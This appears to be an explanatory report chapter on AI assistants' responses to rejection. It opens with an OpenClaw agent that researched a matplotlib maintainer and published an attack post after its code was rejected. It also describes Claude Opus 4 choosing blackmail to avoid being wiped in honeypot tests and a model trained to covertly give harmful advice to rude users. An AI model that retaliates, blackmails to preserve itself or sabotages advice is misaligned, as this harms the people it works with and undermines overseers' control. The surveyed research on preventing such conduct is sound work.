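Gemma responded to rejection by criticizing itself, but in February 2026 another AI agent publicly attacked the person who had rejected its code. That person was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on The Shamblog, gives Shambaugh's account of the incident. The agent's code request and posts are also public, so readers can check the basic sequence of events without relying on Shambaugh's account.

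The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and the internet with little supervision. On 10 February, it opened a pull request from its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, to replace a function in matplotlib with a faster alternative. The agent reported that the change cut the running time by 36%.

Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib's policy requires a human who can show that they understand the code, and the maintainers had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

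The agent responded in the thread with a link to a blog post it had written, as the programmer Willison (2026) also describes in *12th February 2026*. The post was about 1,100 words and had Shambaugh's name in its title. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's first account, the agent had searched for personal information and looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting a "little fiefdom", and blamed the refusal on insecurity.

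In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed "fight back" among its lessons. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

This is retaliation by the definition used here, because the agent ignored the reason for the refusal and attacked the motives of the person who gave it. It could have asked whether matplotlib had other tasks it could take on, or thanked Shambaugh and moved on. Shambaugh handled the conflict much better by explaining the policy in the thread, mostly to help future agents that might read the page understand how to behave.

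The agent later apologised in the thread and in a post titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. Shambaugh's analysis of its GitHub activity shows that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work and apologised before the stretch ended. The repair was incomplete because the agent left the attack online.

### What the operator said

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. Most of their messages were a few words long. When the agent told them about comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont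 ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". That message could have prompted the apology, which would make the apology weaker evidence that the agent can repair a conflict by itself. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

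They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. It first tells the agent that it is important and a "scientific programming God". It then tells the agent to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it is right, and adds, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." What it calls the only real rule forbids being an "asshole" or leaking private information, and permits everything else.

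### Instructions, a human hand or imitation

The instructions are an obvious possible cause. An agent told to resist bullying may treat an ordinary refusal as bullying, and one that believes it is a programming god has little reason to accept a volunteer's judgement. But the file contains no instruction to research people or publish attacks on them, and its rule against being an asshole should have discouraged both.

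It is also uncertain who wrote the SOUL.md file. OpenClaw agents can edit their own, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. Some passages contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like a model's writing. If the agent added the combative lines itself, they would be a result of its behaviour as well as a cause.

A person might also have ordered the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance of that at 20%, the chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5%, and the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. The agent worked day and night at regular intervals and published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But this would also be true if the operator had sent one short message telling the agent to hit back. The operator is anonymous, and no complete log of their messages is public, so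 75% seems to be only a reasonable guess.

The third explanation is imitation. The attack reads like a familiar kind of online post, in which a rejected contributor names a gatekeeper, exposes their supposed hypocrisy and appeals to the public for justice. It includes the line "Let that sink in." If Marks and colleagues are right about how models take on a character, the file and the refusal would together suggest a proud outsider who has just suffered an injustice. People in that position often write angry posts, so a model predicting the next post might write an angry one too.

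The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is consistent with the model having learned the genre well, but it doesn't show what led the agent to write the post. A model with the same knowledge could have written a gracious reply, and the agent did write an apology within days.

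Tracing the attack to particular training documents would be very difficult, because the operator switched between models from several companies and nobody has established which one wrote the post. The three explanations could also all be true. The file could have given the agent its personality, web text could have given it a pattern to follow, and the operator's neglect could have let it publish the post. Post-training may have failed too, since Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked directly through their own websites.

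One incident can't show how common retaliation is. Shambaugh found no other attacks by the same agent, even though it kept submitting code to other projects, whose maintainers may also have rejected it.

Researchers could learn more by replaying the episode in a closed environment. They would give several models the same file, task and refusal, run each a few hundred times, and then repeat the runs without the lines about greatness and not standing down. If the attacks stopped, those lines would be the most likely cause. If the attacks continued, the models' training would be a more likely cause, and comparing base and post-trained versions could help show which stage was responsible. If no model attacked anyone under the original file, it would be more likely that a person had asked for the post.

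## Adding one per cent of synthetic documents to pretraining

After Google had finished training Gemma, Soligo and colleagues changed how it reacts to rejection. Testing changes to pretraining text costs much more, because each version of the text requires training a new model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models from scratch on nearly the same web text, varying only the material about AI. When they added synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the text, the model chose the bad option on 9% of test questions instead of 45%. The questions were about deception and power, not quarrels. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that a small amount of text can shift a model's disposition.

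### The self-fulfilling hypothesis

Many novels and films about AI describe machines turning on their makers, and many research papers warn that this could happen. In a March 2025 essay, Alex Turner suggested that such text might help cause the behaviour it describes, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

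Under the proposed mechanism, a model learns a prior from its pretraining text about how AIs tend to behave. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts that this assistant will behave like those AIs. The hypothesis applies to any common behavior, such as sulking when corrected, as well as to rebellion.

### Four models and 15 million documents

Each of the four main models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be familiar with the format of the test. The models differed as follows:

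- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on text without most of the material about AI. A list of blocked terms caught 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers filled the gaps by repeating other documents.
- The misalignment-added model trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly.
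- The alignment-added model trained on the ordinary text plus the same amount about AIs behaving well.

The synthetic documents began as test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified, or secretly give it the AI's own goals while making it look obedient.

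For each scenario, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and a similar number in which it chooses badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The models were instructed to explain why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative, without copying the wording of the options. They produced nearly 15 million documents in total.

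Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for these. They asked each model every question in eight versions, using four layouts and both orders of the options. The table shows the share of bad choices before any post-training, where guessing would give 50%.

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
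| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment-added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment-added | 9% | 6% |

### Why adding did more than removing

Filtering removed the bad examples without replacing them. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI might act when the stakes are high. Its answers on personality tests were also closer to chance than those of the other models. The alignment documents gave the model something definite to predict, since many describe an AI that considers a harmful option and turns it down for stated reasons.

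One per cent of a corpus can also contain most of the relevant examples. If 0.1% of the ordinary text shows an AI facing such a choice, and half of those AIs choose well, adding good examples equal to 1% of the corpus would raise the share of good choices from 50% to about 95%.

The number of documents can't be the whole explanation, however. There were just as many misalignment documents, yet they raised the share of bad choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. When the researchers added such documents only during midtraining, the share on the article questions rose to 67%. They have no explanation for why a much larger amount, spread over all of training, had less effect.

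The comparison also gives adding documents an advantage over filtering, because the researchers aimed the new documents at the test questions but used a crude filter. They designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it removed harmless pages too. One was a podcast transcript advertising a networking course, in which a guest speculated about war between humans and another intelligent species. A filter that removed only stories of AIs behaving badly might have done better.

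Filtering added little once the alignment documents were included. A model trained with both filtering and alignment documents chose badly on 4% of the article questions, compared with 9% for a model trained with alignment documents but no filtering. That small advantage largely disappeared after post-training. For a developer who wants a model to handle conflict better, writing good examples therefore looks like a more promising first step than searching billions of pages for bad ones.

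### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, closely following the recipe for Olmo 3. They used SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of responses, with no reinforcement learning. They also tested models trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents late in training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it.

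| Model | Bad choices before post-training | After | After, when told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
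| Alignment documents in an extra stage | 1% | 15% | 9% |

These figures are for the article questions. The gap between the unfiltered and alignment-added models shrank from about 36 points to 22 but remained large. The alignment-added model got slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests, not with deception or power.

When the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, adding documents only in midtraining achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that came from adding them throughout. Without that prompt, it achieved about half. The paper's conclusion that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit therefore depends on the prompt.

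The extra stage did better, producing about nine-tenths of the full improvement even without the prompt. The synthetic documents in that stage made up about 0.1% of all the text the model was trained on. A developer could therefore test this method on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the model given alignment documents throughout training, and to 47% for the two given them late. Scores fell most on physical common sense, from 66% to 55%, and on easy science questions, from 85% to 74%. Adding misalignment documents throughout also lowered the average, to 46%, so the drop doesn't seem to come from teaching good conduct. Each condition had only one training run, which cost roughly $35,000, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

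Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B are finished models of about the same size. Olmo 2 chose badly on 17% of the article questions without the special prompt and 8% with it, and Olmo 3 on 15% and 13%. These rates are close to the alignment-added model's 13% and 9%. The documents helped a model with fairly light post-training, but a developer with a fuller training process might gain less. OpenAI researchers later reused the same documents with longer post-training and found that the effect faded, while Anthropic has used similar documents in training Claude.

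### How far the lesson carried

The alignment-added model trained on 2,800 documents for every article question, so it had to some extent practised for those questions. It scored just as well on the textbook questions, which were new to it, so it hadn't simply memorised what to do in each scenario. But the textbook questions weren't very different from what it had practised, because Claude wrote both sets in the same format and on much the same risks.

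Multiple choice is also an easy test. Tice and colleagues tested the questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, and choosing them doesn't show that a model would act that way.

This problem would be worse in a test of conflict. Almost anyone can see that "You're right, I've fixed it" is a better reply to criticism than "Nobody asked you". Gemma could write calm replies too, yet its replies became distressed after several rejections. The researchers chose single questions because their models were too small for long tasks.

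Less targeted documents did much worse. The researchers tried two collections of stories during midtraining, both on top of filtered text. One was classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. It contained 881 million tokens, more than the targeted documents used at that stage. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name.

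The second collection helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was this character. But the researchers compared this model with the unfiltered one, so some of the improvement may have come from the filtering. They suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes decisions. The targeted documents also resembled the test much more closely. Novels about patient people might likewise do little to help an assistant stay patient with a user who keeps rejecting its answers.

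The study comes closest to conflict in a personality test with about 8,000 questions. In one, a human asks an AI whether it would be all right to destroy someone's business in revenge for damage to their own. The good answers suggest talking to the other person or improving one's own business, and the bad ones suggest hacking and spreading rumours. The question is about retaliation, although the AI is only giving advice.

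The results are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, the alignment documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but according to the chart's caption, a model trained on misalignment documents scored lowest. Scores for agreeableness and other ordinary traits barely differed between models, and post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. Documents about high-stakes decisions don't seem to have made the models much nicer in general.

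The documents also did not protect models from bad training later. The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the alignment-added model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a trading game. A few later examples that favoured the opposite goal, just 2% of the total, overrode 190 million tokens of midtraining.

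When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming, the rates of bad choices stayed about the same. So the disposition could survive unrelated training, but not training that pushed against it. If the same is true of conflict, a few thousand conversations that reward grovelling could undo the effect of a great deal of text about standing firm politely.

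Some of the same researchers later tried another way of dealing with bad training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about AIs that are allowed to misbehave for research purposes in a special mode, marked by an invented word, and that behave normally outside it. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on risky advice while telling it that it was in the special mode.

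When tested without any mention of the mode, the model gave misaligned responses in 17% of tests on other subjects, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. However, the method didn't work reliably on smaller and larger models from the same family. It also did no better than the simpler method of telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from documents where a kind of behaviour belongs. Forum fights could perhaps stay in a corpus if other documents made clear that assistants don't take part in them.

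### Why a model may need some bad examples

Developers usually try to remove toxic text before training, but some researchers have looked for ways to use it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attempts. In one, from 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of models with about 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

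In 2025, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain what was wrong with the content. They also turned the worst pages into examples of someone refusing a harmful request. This made the finished models more likely to stay safe after further training on harmless material.

Sam and colleagues used the same rewritten material to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They introduced it at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. Models trained only on safe text unless the rewritten material had been introduced. When the base models were given the beginning of a harmful request to continue, using the standard way of generating text, the one that never saw the rewritten material was the least safe. That model had also missed the examples of refusals, so its lack of exposure to harmful subjects may not explain the result. But the result suggests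 that keeping a subject out of the training text is a poor way to teach a model how to respond to it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hostile text without rewriting it. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of text from C4, mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussions. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

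The more 4chan text a base model trained on, the more toxic its output became. But it also got better at recognising toxicity, and its own toxicity became easier to reduce. The researchers reduced it by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it as the model writes. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on none. Beyond a certain share, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

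Li and colleagues think the reason lies in how a model stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v is the direction of a concept, with length 1, they define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Entanglement is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples, its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something harmless, suppressing one will damage the other.

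The same might be true of good behaviour that is rare in the training text. A model that has seen few people concede one point while holding firm on another might represent conceding a point and giving in with almost the same direction. Training it to admit mistakes would then also make it more likely to abandon correct answers. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by measuring how much the two directions overlap in models trained on different amounts of such text.

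The misalignment-added model partly fits this account. After post-training it made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model, as if early exposure had made the bad behaviour easier to correct. But the model that had misalignment documents only in midtraining still did worse than the unfiltered one, so bad examples may help early in training but do harm near the end.

Together, these studies are a good reason for keeping some hostile exchanges in a corpus, but a weaker reason for adding more, since the web already supplies plenty. Li and colleagues call 25% an exaggerated share and advise against it.

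### A test with compassion for animals

People write a great deal about AI risk, but good handling of conflict may be more like a value that ordinary text seldom expresses. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly because training data contains so little about it. They compared two ways of teaching this value to Llama 3.1 8B, a model that had already finished its ordinary training.

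One version of the model trained on synthetic memos, research abstracts and news reports. These documents describe competent institutions taking animal welfare into account and getting better results, but contain no instructions to care about animals. The other version trained on questions and answers in which someone asks about an animal and an assistant replies compassionately.

The researchers tested both with 26 questions and had a language model judge the replies. In one question, a marine biologist wants advice on bringing newly discovered sea creatures back to the laboratory. Another is about spraying a cornfield infested with aphids and doesn't mention animal welfare, so the model has to raise the subject itself. These questions are a better test than multiple choice because the model has to write a reply, not just recognise a good one.

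| Average score | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents at first had a much larger effect than the question-and-answer examples, but the comparison was uneven. Both models trained on roughly 2,500 examples, but the documents were far longer, and the question-and-answer model learned only from the answers. The document model therefore learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, and the question-and-answer model from 0.19 million. The documents' larger effect might have come from their format or from there being 27 times as much text.

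Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this problem, but still conclude that the documents' effect was more robust. Their figures don't support that very well, because the documents' lead shrank from 36 points to six, and then to half a point, which was no longer statistically significant.

The scores also reflect general skill at answering questions. The question-and-answer version improved by 11 points during training unrelated to animals. In a separate experiment, ordinary training nearly doubled a base model's score, from about 10% to between 17% and 20%. A test of how models handle conflict could have the same flaw, since a model that writes clearer replies may seem to handle criticism better.

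It is a little surprising that 5,000 ordinary examples could erase this effect when millions of conversations only weakened the one Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant. The amount of text may matter too, since even the smallest amount Tice and colleagues used was about 100 times what Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

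The kind of later training also seems to matter. In another of their experiments, ordinary SFT greatly reduced the model's compassion, while reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback did not. In the same experiment, documents claiming that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures worked better than documents that were only about animal welfare. Text about how assistants respond to criticism might therefore help an assistant more than text about how people respond to it.

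The most encouraging result for conflict is that the animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards humans. The comparison was with documents about urban density, produced in the same way, and the difference survived later training. One of the 15 questions asks how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office every morning. Another asks how important it is to respect a human decision that the AI thinks is wrong.

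These are close to ordinary friction and disagreement. But the models in this comparison often drifted into gibberish or other languages. Compassion also isn't the same as handling a conflict well, since a very compassionate assistant might tell a user that a bad poem is good.

The documents also presented invented research findings as fact, with statistics and the names of real institutions. A model trained on enough of them might learn to treat some of the claims as true. Conflict data could avoid this problem, because a story about someone accepting criticism doesn't need any false facts.

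### What a version for conflict would need

None of these experiments tested what a model does when someone criticises or rejects its work, but their results suggest how to design one that would. The documents should show AI assistants in conflicts like the ones they will face, because general stories about kind AIs had much less effect. The documents should also show the temptation to respond badly, as well as the good response. In one document, a maintainer might close an agent's pull request. The agent would start to draft an angry post, realise that the maintainer had given a fair reason, and ask whether there was another task it could do.

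Some of the documents should show an assistant politely refusing to change a correct answer. If every assistant in them apologised, a model could learn to apologise whether or not it was wrong.

Writing the documents would be cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion synthetic tokens, which would be 1% of Olmo 3's midtraining text. Most of the cost would come from training and testing. As in the test proposed earlier for base models, every model would need the same post-training before the eight-turn conversations. The researchers should also test each model on kinds of conflict the documents don't cover. If all the documents were about rejected code, for example, the test could include a user who insults the assistant's advice about a family argument.

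A control model should train on the same number of documents about assistants doing ordinary work without any conflict. Otherwise an improvement might come from training on documents about competent assistants in general. Another model could train on examples of human characters handling conflict well, to test whether the examples need to be about AI.

Even if adding synthetic documents clearly worked, that wouldn't prove that a shortage of good examples had caused the original problem. In the study by Tice and colleagues, filtering alone, which added no good examples, cut bad choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. Synthetic documents might also improve how an assistant handles conflict even if the web already contains enough good examples to learn from. Testing whether the shortage matters would require a removal experiment like the one outlined earlier.

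## Anthropic's synthetic stories and advice conversations

Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs making high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories also show an AI getting through ordinary difficult conversations with its users. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, describes these stories and is probably the closest published attempt to supply the missing examples of good conduct under pressure. In tests, the stories made Claude much less likely to blackmail people. They may also have made it better at taking criticism, but the main tests covered only blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes.

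### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an AI that can read and send a company's emails learns that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The AI can accept being wiped or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. Researchers call a scenario like this a honeypot because it tempts the model with a harmful way to reach its goal.

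Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, or training in other skills might have had bad side effects. They favour the third, that the safety training had a gap and the model fell back on its pretraining prior. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the model had little practice at behaving well while running someone's email. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

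In the earlier name test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often under other names, which fits this account. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so the training wasn't causing the problem but didn't remove it.

These results count against the first explanation more than the second, because the smaller version concentrated on safety data and left out most of the training in other skills. The name test shows that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on its name. But a model playing an AI with another name could be drawing on science fiction or on anything else it has learned.

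If the diagnosis is right, the pretraining prior should matter most in conflicts that safety training covers poorly. Developers train assistants on many chats, including some with rude users, but probably on far fewer cases where the assistant is an agent and a maintainer has just closed its pull request.

### Stories about an AI that stays calm

To change the prior, Kutasov and colleagues first generated 14 million tokens of fiction. They gave a base model Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, followed by a note introducing a story about a superintelligent AI, supposedly written by Claude. The base model then wrote the story. The prompt didn't mention blackmail or anything else in the tests.

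They trained a second base model on these stories and then on a general set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than a model trained only on the chats. The stories were the only difference between the two, but other stories might have helped as well.

A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, comes much closer to depicting conflict. Because models learn about characters largely from writing about people, Kutasov and colleagues wanted these stories to show good "mental health". The AI in them sets healthy boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories are about a hard conversation with a user.

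The stories also narrate what the AI is thinking, which a chat transcript can't easily do, so they could show the model how to choose a reply as well as what to write. Suppose a user says, "This is useless, you've wasted my afternoon." In a transcript, the AI might reply, "I'm sorry about your afternoon. The second formula was wrong, and here is the corrected one." A story could add that the AI felt an urge to apologise for everything, checked which part of the complaint was right, and found that only the formula needed fixing.

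Adding these stories to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall to between about 7% and about 15%. Some of the improvement may have come from training on more text, since the comparison was with the earlier documents alone.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that the psychological content matters, but they say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Tice and colleagues got a weak result from classic fiction with a kind AI added, which is one reason to doubt that any such stories would be enough, although that AI was often only a side character. A better test would compare the 12,000 stories with an equal number about a kind AI that never meets a hostile user or doubts itself.

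### Documents about the constitution

Anthropic combined the stories with a larger collection of documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents of each subtype. Another copy of Claude revised every draft, and a final step scored the results so the researchers could discard the weak ones. The instructions prohibited made-up facts about the world and called for a range of opinions, including criticism of the constitution.

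A large mixture of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% of tests, which is still unsafe. In another experiment, training on more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million.

These results suggest that a model applies generated examples to new situations, since training on stories about an AI changed how the model behaved when it had access to an email account. So λ, the weight a synthetic case carries when the model faces a real one, seems to be above zero.

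However, the transfer was incomplete. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### How stories can teach retaliation

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how stories affect a model's response to insults. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human.

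The researchers then had another model play a user seeking advice in 12 new situations. In one, a kitchen circuit breaker keeps tripping. The fine-tuned model gave safe advice at first, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on polite stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

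This is retaliation, even though the tone stays friendly. It is some of the most direct evidence that rare examples can shape how an assistant handles conflict. Stories with an insult made up only 1.7% of the collection, but the helper retaliated in every one of them. This fits the earlier point that, once a conflict has begun, a behavior's share of conflicts matters more than its share of documents.

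A real corpus would be much less consistent. It would show people answering insults in many different ways, among trillions of tokens about other things. The experiment also taught a bad habit, and a good one might take more or fewer examples to teach.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* supports the idea of narrating a character's inner state. Its stories feature a helper who gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but whose body language suggests they dislike the work. After the model was trained on these stories, it was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Developers should therefore be careful with stories in which an AI answers politely while silently resenting the user, because the model might learn the resentment.

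The assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, it was more likely to pick up the helpful characters' habit. Stories about people might therefore help teach an assistant to handle conflict, as long as the people behave like assistants. By the same logic, an expert who is usually generous but snaps at a rude beginner could be a worse influence than a troll.

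### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Stories were one part of Anthropic's approach. Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude on situations very similar to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the AI declined to act unethically, and used them for SFT.

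Claude declined in every conversation, and the situations were very similar to those in the three honeypots, yet training on the conversations reduced the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new replies after adding an instruction to the prompt that encouraged Claude to think about its ethics and values. They removed the instruction before training. Claude again declined in every conversation, but was more likely to explain why. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3%.

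| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, AI declines and gives its reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons appeared in the reply a user would see, because the researchers had turned off Claude's private reasoning for all of this data. When they limited each set to exactly 8,000 conversations, the results were similar, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

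The instruction that worked best of those tried on this data also describes a way of handling disagreement. When Claude found a rule unjust, it was to make its opinion clear and argue for changing the rule, but leave the final decision to humans. In one resulting conversation, an AI thinks the measure of its performance is unfair. It refuses to falsify the data, explains its objection and looks for a proper way to raise it.

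But this makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. The replies contained more reasoning and also showed a particular attitude to rules and authority, and either could have contributed.

The weak result from demonstrations alone may help explain why SFT on 650 calm replies didn't help Gemma, since many of those replies may not have shown why staying calm made sense. But Gemma's training set was far smaller, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

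### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient data didn't put the AI in a dilemma at all. In what Kutasov and colleagues call the "difficult advice" conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude produced the conversations in several steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections and used them to invent difficult situations with fairly high stakes.
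2. It drafted the user's message for each situation, along with any background instructions.
3. It revised the message to sound more like a real person, for example by cutting introductions and unnecessary background.
4. It wrote a first answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
5. It reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

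In an example the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid faces fast-moving cyberattacks. A rule requires human approval for any defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect wants to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude acknowledges the problem but declines to pick a number, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests ways to speed up approval and disagrees with changing the rule just because another company was attacked.

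Claude handles this mild disagreement well by taking the user's worry seriously while still questioning the proposal. But the user, an architect, is polite and never replies, so the example doesn't show what Claude should do if a user calls its answer useless.

Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like the tests. The model trained on the conversations also did better than the others on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on situations like the tests may have taught Claude to recognise the tests more than to behave well in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

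Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only three points below the original model's. Skipping the revision of the user's message made little difference, with a rate of 2%. The unrevised answers already came from a capable model instructed to follow the constitution, so a developer might easily have thought them good enough. Training on a few thousand first drafts of gracious replies to criticism could also have almost no effect.

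Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. In the scenario with Kyle, a model trained on the advice listed five options, including blackmail, spreading gossip and raising legitimate concerns. It decided to accept being wiped because the company's new leaders were entitled to different priorities.

A similar set of conversations could cover conflict, with users asking how to answer a harsh review, whether to keep arguing with a colleague, or what to do after a maintainer rejects their code. If the blackmail result carries over, training a model to give good advice on other people's conflicts might also teach it to handle its own.

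### How much the reasons matter

Other researchers have tested whether reasons help, with mixed results. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model in a deliberately trivial habit, putting its answers to mathematics questions in a box. When asked about other subjects, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. The figure rose to 94.5% when each training example also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box", or its equivalent in code.

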